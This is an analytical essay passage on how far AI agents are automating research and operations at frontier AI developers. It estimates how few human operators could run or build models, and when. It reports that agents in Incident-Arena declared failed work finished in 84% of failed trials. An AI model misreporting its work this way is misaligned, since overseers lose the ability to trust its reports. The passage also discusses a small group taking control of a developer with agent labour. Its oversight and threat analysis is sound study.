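OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a classification from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The "run" phase includes training runs, hardware and serving, so it is closest to the technical stack. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing more of every type of work, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output.

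The clearest sign that agents had taken over work from particular people came from OpenAI's internal technical support. Several teams had held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main support channel also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Researchers evidently needed less help from infrastructure specialists, but the team that ended its sessions used the time to improve other systems.

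### Why running time is not labour replaced

The 3.1 workdays are total agent running time, or 24.8 agent-hours for each human workday, as Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. That is about the same as one agent running day and night for every researcher at work. Kahn (2026) misread the figure as days of research output in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

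Suppose a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug for six hours each and uses the best result. The agents have run for a total of 24 hours, or three workdays, but they may have saved her only an afternoon. If they took twice as long, the total would be six workdays for the same result. The total would also rise if she had them run experiments that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

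Running time can also understate the agents' contribution. In METR's tests, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might do four hours of human work in one hour. We can't convert 3.1 agent-workdays into a number of employees without knowing what the agents finished, how much of it was useful and who would otherwise have done it.

Anthropic's figures on code have a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes from this increase that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling a researcher's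 output doesn't mean the company can do without that researcher.

### Success rates and the choice of tasks

OpenAI's September study also tried to measure whether agents succeed. An AI classifier judged the outcomes of tasks that researchers delegated, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of the groups. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't report how long these interventions took, and the effect on staffing would be very different if a typical one was an hour of debugging rather than a one-minute correction.

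OpenAI published a second study, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. Agents now complete 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

This suggests a 50% time horizon of a little under three hours on OpenAI's own research tasks, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours METR measured on its tests. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the gap stays the same, agents would reach 27 hours on OpenAI's tasks about a year after reaching it on METR's. A tenfold gap is larger than the twofold or threefold gap Redwood Research estimated, but smaller than the 33-fold gap Naam calculated at 80% success.

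The average combines very different results for different types of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Checking a training run is much closer to an operator's daily work. Writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model, matters more to a company that wants to release a new model or make its service cheaper. A crew that only keeps an existing model running can leave most of that code alone. But checking a run is easier than repairing one, and a success rate of 79% would leave many problems for people to find.

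The difference between task types also makes the trend harder to interpret, because a change in the mix of tasks can raise overall success even if agents don't improve. For example, if staff gave agents only these two kinds of task, and agents always succeeded at 79% of the checks and 25% of the coding, raising checks from 30% to 50% of the tasks would raise overall success from 41% to 52%. OpenAI's staff did use agents more for monitoring runs between January and August, so this could explain some of the rise since March.

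Other changes in delegation would have the opposite effect. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly give agents longer and higher-level tasks. If tasks within the two-to-four-hour group also became harder, a constant success rate would suggest that agents had improved. Researchers also learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them, or write clearer instructions. That raises the success rate, but a person still has to do the work they stopped delegating.

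The classifier also adds some uncertainty, because in September OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often on those tasks, perhaps because a vague goal makes both the work and the judging harder, the published success rates are too high. A fixed set of real tasks, repeated every few months and graded by people, would avoid most of these problems.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

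OpenAI measured itself, while Anthropic let METR examine its records, which gives outsiders a partial check on what the company says. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

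METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast, so one year brought roughly two years of earlier progress. The table gives the main sources of uncertainty:

| Estimate of acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
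| Range across other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Values that wouldn't surprise METR | About 1.3 or 3 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' are. All the estimates concern well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track ability in messier work.

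METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and the AI Futures Project then based its forecast for 2027 on that judgement. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Hiring may be one of them, since more researchers could also speed up progress.

The finding most relevant to staffing is that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". An acceleration of 1.9 is therefore possible while people still work on all the most important parts.

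METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, Lorica reports. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Readers therefore can't see how METR weighed possible bottlenecks such as a shortage of computing power or of people to supervise agents. A shortage of supervisors would matter a great deal here, because a company that needs more of them is far from being able to run on five people.

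Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said it removed most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers. The removed material included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. METR acknowledged that public readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

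That judgement seems reasonably but not perfectly independent. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

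### Anthropic's August risk report

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the company's August assessment of the dangers of automating its research. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

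In the public version of its report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

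The difference between 1.97 and two is far smaller than the error in either figure, but outsiders who saw only the public version would have thought Anthropic was more confident than it was. A public statement that agents can't yet replace a certain team could mislead in the same way if the private estimate were close to the threshold.

METR had been more critical in May, when it reviewed the February edition of the report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Part of the problem was a staff survey about AI use that had a small sample and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. A survey that asked engineers whether the stack could run without them would have the same problem, and the engineers would have an interest in the answer.

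### More agents and more staff

OpenAI's staff has more than doubled, from 770 in November 2023 to thousands now, while agents have taken on a growing share of its technical work. Anthropic also has thousands of employees. DeepSeek is much smaller, at least in the part of the company that builds models, with about 270 people credited for research and engineering on DeepSeek-V4.

DeepSeek's list is almost as long as OpenAI's credits for GPT-4, which contain 284 different names, even though DeepSeek had much better AI tools in 2026 than OpenAI had when it built GPT-4. The comparison is loose, because the two companies may credit people differently and DeepSeek was building a more advanced model. But it suggests that much of OpenAI's growth since 2023 reflects the size of its business and its ambitions rather than the minimum staff needed to train a model.

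One reading of growing staff numbers is that people remain necessary. Agents do more, but somebody has to choose their tasks, correct them halfway and do what they can't. On the other reading, agents have greatly reduced the people needed for any given amount of work, but companies spend the gain on doing more. A simple example shows how both could produce the same headcount:

| | Company A | Company B |
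|---|---|---|
| Operations staff before agents | 100 | 100 |
| Operations staff now | 200 | 200 |
| Amount of work compared with before | 2 times | 10 times |
| People needed for the original amount of work | 100 | 20 |

Both companies have doubled their staff. But if a small group took over and cut the work back to its original level, company A would still need 100 people and company B only 20, assuming staffing needs fall in proportion to the work.

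The second reading fits what OpenAI says about its own use of agents. In an essay, OpenAI argues that "more work becomes worth doing" as models improve, and gives its research organisation as an example. Among researchers who run experiments, the number of experiments per person reached a record in August, though computing power had grown too. Similarly, the support team that ended its office hours used the time for other improvements. The interventions in longer tasks fit the first reading better. Both readings are probably partly true, in proportions that vary by team.

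### Whether firms shrink or widen

In *The future of the firm*, OpenAI employees Asirvatham and Mokski consider how AI might change companies before it can do everything. The views are their own, not OpenAI's. The essay draws on economic research but contains no new data, according to a detailed Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까*.

The essay describes three places where AI could enter a company. It could work under each employee, who becomes a manager of agents. It could form teams alongside human ones, and the company may then need fewer people, but those who remain would have wider responsibilities. Or it could work between executives and staff, gathering information for the executives and centralising decisions. Asirvatham and Mokski expect some of each.

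Their example of the first is an invented accountant called Jace, whose agents do the spreadsheets. His team doesn't shrink, because other departments have become more productive and need more accounting, and because executives don't understand the data well enough to direct the agents themselves. If AI can do 90% of a job, the employee may be left with the other 10%, or may take on a goal ten times as large.

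The larger goal requires that people still add something to the work and that customers want ten times as much of it. Otherwise the company will need fewer people or shorter hours. AI research easily meets the second condition for now, since a developer in a race can nearly always use another good experiment if it has the computing power. Operations may not meet it, because nobody wants ten times as many restarts or password resets. So once agents can handle a stack of a given size, its operators have less reason to stay in the same jobs. A developer can postpone this by adding data centres, but only while it keeps growing.

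Asirvatham and Mokski also argue that AI with a broader range of skills is harder to build but easier for a company to adopt. Ordinary employees have to fit a narrow tool into their own work, while an executive can bring in AI to do a whole team's job. If so, headcount could keep rising while agents do parts of many jobs, then fall quickly once they can do whole ones, and growth up to 2026 would be a poor guide to later headcount. Executives could also replace a team without its help, which is the situation that worries Forethought.

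### Figures that would separate the two readings

A developer could distinguish between these interpretations by comparing human effort with the amount of work in each of the four functions. Its incident logs and on-call schedules already contain most of the data it needs.

| Internal figure | If people remain necessary | If the gain goes into doing more |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours per 1,000 similar incidents | Roughly constant | Falls steeply |
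| Human hours to complete a training run of the same size | Roughly constant | Falls steeply |
| What staff do after agents take over their tasks | Supervise the same work | Move to new projects |
| Effect of a month with half the operators | More outages and stalled runs | Mostly delayed projects |

The comparison has to use similar incidents, because agents will take the easy ones first. Suppose people used to spend ten minutes on each of 900 easy incidents and three hours on each of 100 hard ones, for a total of 450 hours. Once agents handle all the easy ones, people deal with a tenth as many incidents but still spend 300 hours on them, two-thirds of the original total. Counting only escalations would therefore make the stack look much closer to running without people than it is.

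Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research and development AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they allocate computing power. The first two would help, but neither measures headcount. AI's share of the work could rise from 80% to 90% because agents took over half of the people's work, or because agents' work more than doubled while people's work stayed the same. To tell which happened, outsiders would also need the hours people worked in each function.

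Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could collect these hours without revealing much about how Anthropic trains its models, so the company would have less reason to redact the hours than the evidence METR saw.

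## A worked estimate of staff numbers and dates

No AI company has published how many hours its operators work, so any estimate of staff numbers has to assume some of its inputs. The ones below are illustrative, and anyone with better figures can replace them. The basic calculation is

operators needed = incidents per week × share agents can't resolve × human hours per case ÷ productive hours per person

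Suppose a stack has 500 incidents a week, each case that reaches a person takes three hours, and each person has 30 productive hours a week:

| Agents resolve | Cases left for people | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 50 |
| 64% | 180 | 18 |
| 90% | 50 | 5 |
| 95% | 25 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 5 | 0.5 |

The 64% is the best score in Incident-Arena, the test of repairs on live applications, so it is only a rough guide to real incidents. The 500 is close to ByteDance's rate of about 460 hard training failures a week, meaning failures with no clear error message. Three hours may be too low, because Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter on how its reliability engineers work, gives an average of six hours of human work per incident, including the written review and bug fixes afterwards. Using six hours would double every figure in the last column.

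A developer is unlikely to run short of agents. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run GPT-5 as about seven million "digital workers" (range 400,000 to 300 million) on tasks the model could do, while the work in this estimate would occupy 50 people. The agents would also be cheap. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $3.28 per attempt in the tests by Fu and colleagues, so one attempt at each of 500 incidents would cost about $1,600.

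### Covering nights and weekends

The 2.5 people in the table couldn't cover every night. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people at 40 hours each, or about 4.7 if each is away for six weeks a year. A handful of operators could therefore keep only one person on duty around the clock.

Engineers on call can sleep as long as they respond within minutes, but this doesn't greatly reduce the number of people needed. Google wants its reliability engineers to spend at most a quarter of their time on call. It usually has two on call at once, so a team at one site needs at least eight. If two sites share the work to avoid night shifts, each needs six. In practice, many teams treated seven per site as the minimum, according to an article from USENIX, a computing association. Five people could keep one engineer on call within Google's limit, but without a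 regular backup.

One seat could just about handle the 25 cases a week that agents leave at 95%. Google's limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift allows 28. But cases don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and vary widely in length, then

average wait = hours per case × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

With 25 three-hour cases a week, the person on duty is busy 45% of the time, and a new case waits an average of 2.4 hours before anyone starts on it. With five cases a week, the average wait falls to 18 minutes. A training run can survive a wait of 2.4 hours, but a single outage that long would use up more than three months of the downtime allowed at 99.9% availability.

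Operators can also get too few cases to stay in practice. Google warns that engineers who rarely deal with live systems lose touch with them and discover what they don't know only during an incident. Five operators whose agents resolve 99% of incidents would each get about one case per week, and those would be the hardest ones, so the operators would need regular drills.

### Silent failures and approvals

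The basic calculation assumes that agents hand over every case they can't resolve. But in Incident-Arena, agents declared the work finished in 1,631 of 1,948 failed trials, or 84%. A company that rewarded agents for asking for help could probably get a lower rate. Suppose half of the unresolved cases are silent failures, which an agent wrongly reports as fixed. Suppose also that each silent failure takes six hours, because someone has to discover it and undo the agent's changes before fixing the problem.

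Some actions also need human approval. Suppose 40 actions a week each need three signatures, and each signature takes ten minutes. The fuller calculation is

operators needed = (hours on escalations + hours on silent failures + hours on approvals) ÷ productive hours per person

If 95% of cases are resolved, the remaining 25 split into 12.5 escalations, which take 37.5 hours, and 12.5 silent failures, which take 75 hours. Approvals add 20 hours. The total is 132.5 hours, which is work for 4.4 people instead of 2.5. The company needs 4.4 people for this work, 4.2 for continuous cover or three as approvers, whichever is largest. It therefore needs five people, with very little slack.

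Approvals could easily take more time than repairs. If three people had to sign for all 500 repairs, signing would take 250 hours a week, or the working time of 8.3 people. Google's *AI in SRE* describes a risk assessment of every action an agent proposes, which considers factors such as active incidents and the time of day. A developer could use a similar check to send only risky actions to people.

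Because some failures are silent, poor agents can also create more work than they save. On these assumptions, an incident that agents fail to resolve takes an average of 4.5 hours, compared with three if a person had handled it from the start. Agents therefore save labour only if they resolve more than a third of incidents, and approvals raise that threshold. The weakest system that Clark and colleagues tested would barely help, and the methods that Tian and colleagues tested under a flood of faults would add work overall.

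### Which input matters most

The table starts from the example of 4.4 operators and changes one input at a time. It shows only the workload, so a stack that needs continuous cover still takes about five people even where the result is below 4.2.

| Input | Value in the example | Range | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share agents can't resolve | 5% | 1% to 36% | 1.4 to 27.7 |
| Incidents per week | 500 | 100 to 3,400 | 1.4 to 26.2 |
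| Actions that need three signatures | 40 | 0 to 500 | 3.8 to 12.1 |
| Hours per escalation (silent failures take double) | 3 | 1 to 6 | 1.9 to 8.2 |
| Productive hours per person | 30 | 40 to 20 | 3.3 to 6.6 |
| Unresolved cases that are silent failures | 50% | 0% to 84% | 3.2 to 5.3 |

The estimate of staff numbers depends most on the share of cases that agents can't resolve. If agents go from resolving 95% of cases to 99%, the number left for people falls to a fifth. To predict staff numbers, a developer would therefore have to measure this share to within a percentage point or so, and benchmarks are far less precise than that.

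The number of incidents matters almost as much, and a crew has more control over it. The upper end of the range, 3,400, is ByteDance's weekly total including easy failures. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which faulty code and configuration caused 39.5% of high-severity incidents. A crew that releases new models can't freeze all its software, but if freezing could prevent that share of all its incidents, 500 a week would fall to about 300, and the example would need 2.9 operators' worth of work instead of 4.4.

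### Services that ran on few engineers

The messaging service WhatsApp had 32 engineers when Facebook agreed to buy it in February 2014. Sequoia Capital's *WhatsApp Milestone* says they ran a service that processed 50 billion messages a day with more than 99.9% uptime. As an investor in WhatsApp, Sequoia had reason to praise it, but Facebook (2014) also reported 450 million monthly users. Business Insider's *Facebook's WhatsApp does something very different than Google* (2016) reports that the number of users doubled in the two years after the sale, while the engineering team grew only from about 35 to 57.

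If WhatsApp's 32 engineers had spent half their productive time on operations, they could have handled about 160 three-hour incidents a week. The real number was probably lower, because they also had to write apps for seven platforms. The assumption of 500 incidents therefore implies a much more troublesome system than WhatsApp's, which seems right for a company that also trains frontier models. WhatsApp did one simple job, deleted messages from its servers after delivery, and had no training clusters to run or weights to protect.

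WhatsApp also had more than six times as many engineers as a team of five. If those engineers had spent all their productive time on operations, agents would have had to resolve 91% of that work before five people could take over. This estimate allows for silent failures and approvals.

Twitter is a better test of what happens when a company shrinks suddenly. It had about 7,500 employees when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. By January 2023 it had about 1,300 active employees, including fewer than 550 full-time engineers, according to company records described in *Twitter's headcount reduced to 1,300 employees, report says* (Nair, 2023). Musk disputed this and said the total was about 2,300. In April he told the BBC it was about 1,500, TechCentral reports.

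The service kept running, but it broke more often. The internet monitoring group NetBlocks counted at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022 (Techdirt, 2023). In March, a single bad configuration change broke links and images and took down many of the company's internal tools. Platformer's *How a single engineer brought down Twitter on Monday* reports that only one reliability engineer was working on the project, and that repairs took all morning because few people who knew the systems remained.

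This exposes a flaw in the formula, which treats the number of incidents as independent of the number of staff. If incidents doubled after the developer in the example cut its crew to five, it would need 8.2 people instead of 4.4. Twitter's cuts may not have caused all the extra outages, though. Musk was also changing the product quickly, and the March failure came from a project to charge for access to Twitter's data. Some employees blamed fragile code that predated him.

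Twitter, now called X, has since shrunk further. Its head of product said in February 2026 that it had about 30 core engineers and that he was customer support for some 500 million people (Shibu, 2026, *Here’s What It Is Really Like to Report to Elon Musk*). But engineers at Musk's AI company, xAI, also support the team (NDTV, *X Head Of Product Claims Company Operates With Skeleton Crew Of 30*). X dropped one of its colour themes because it didn't have the capacity to maintain several.

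These numbers exclude staff at the outside networks and suppliers that both companies relied on. They are good evidence that a few dozen engineers can serve hundreds of millions of people, but weak evidence about how many people it takes to train models or protect their weights.

### From staff numbers to dates

To turn staff numbers into dates, we need to know when agents will resolve a given share of the work. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, an economics paper on how AI changes the size of research groups, uses a simple formula:

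share agents resolve = time horizon ÷ (time horizon + typical task length)

If the typical incident would take a skilled newcomer three hours, agents with a three-hour horizon resolve half of all incidents, and agents with a 27-hour horizon resolve 90%. Once agents resolve most incidents, each further doubling of the horizon roughly halves the share left unresolved.

The three sets of assumptions for keeping existing models running are:

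| Assumption | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per week without agents | 1,500 hours (50 people) | 3,000 hours (100 people) | 6,000 hours (200 people) |
| Agents' horizon on real work in November 2026 | 9 hours | 2.7 hours | 49 minutes |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| Delay before the company relies on the agents | 6 months | 15 months | 24 months |

The horizons are the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured, divided by three, ten and 33 to reflect different estimates of how much harder real work is than METR's tests. The middle doubling time is close to the 135 days that Greenblatt gives for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the slow one is close to his historical figure of 210 days. The delays span Fourie's range of six months to two years for adoption and output.

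Building better models takes more work, so the calculation assumes four times as many hours, in line with OpenAI's GPT-4 credits. It also assumes that a typical task takes seven hours, near the middle of Fourie's range of two to 24 hours for research. The other assumptions stay the same, including that half of unresolved work fails silently and takes twice as long, and that approvals take 20 hours.

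For example, here is the middle date for five people to keep existing models running:

1. Five people have 150 productive hours a week. Approvals take 20, which leaves 130.
2. Silent failures raise the average time for unresolved work by half, so agents can leave only 87 of the original 3,000 hours, or 2.9%.
3. Resolving the other 97.1% takes a horizon of about 101 hours on real work.
4. Growing from 2.7 hours to 101 takes 5.2 doublings, or 23.5 months, which gives November 2028.
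5. The 15-month delay moves the date to February 2030.

The same steps give the other dates, which are original estimates and not published forecasts. "Early" means January to April, "mid" May to August, and "late" September to December.

| What has to continue | People needed | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing models | 50 | Already | Mid-2028 | Early 2031 |
| Running existing models | 10 | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | Late 2032 |
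| Running existing models | 5 | Early 2028 | Early 2030 | Mid-2033 |
| Running existing models | 1 | Late 2028 | Early 2031 | Late 2034 |
| Building better models | 50 | Late 2027 | Late 2029 | Early 2033 |
| Building better models | 10 | Late 2028 | Late 2030 | Mid-2034 |
| Building better models | 5 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 | Early 2035 |
| Building better models | 1 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Mid-2036 |

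The rows for one person apply only if a single signature is enough for each approval and nobody covers nights or weekends. A company that kept continuous cover or a three-person quorum would never get down to one person, however good its agents became.

In every column, the number of operators needed falls from ten to five in about four to eight months. A company that waited to add safeguards until it needed just ten operators would have little time before it needed only a handful.

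The fast and slow dates for five people to run existing models are more than five years apart, and no single assumption explains the gap. Replacing one middle assumption with its fast or slow value changes the middle date by this much:

| Assumption changed | Fast value | Slow value |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 5 months earlier | 12 months later |
| Delay | 9 months earlier | 9 months later |
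| Horizon on real work | 8 months earlier | 8 months later |
| Amount of work | 5 months earlier | 5 months later |

The delay matters most for insiders. A small group that had taken control could skip the months of trials, which would bring the middle date for running existing models with five people forward to late 2028. But it would also miss the period in which a company learns what its agents can't do.

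Even the dates in the fast column are later than some forecasts, because they assume a constant doubling time. Lifland and colleagues instead expect AI to speed up its own improvement and to be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027. If they are right, a handful of people could build better models well before early 2029, and operations might replace research as the bottleneck.

The formula may also be too optimistic, because it assumes agents can eventually resolve nearly everything. Fourie's full model includes a share of tasks that AI can never take over. In the middle case, five people can handle only 2.9% of the work of running existing models. If 3% of that work permanently needed a human, five people could never keep up with it, although ten could.
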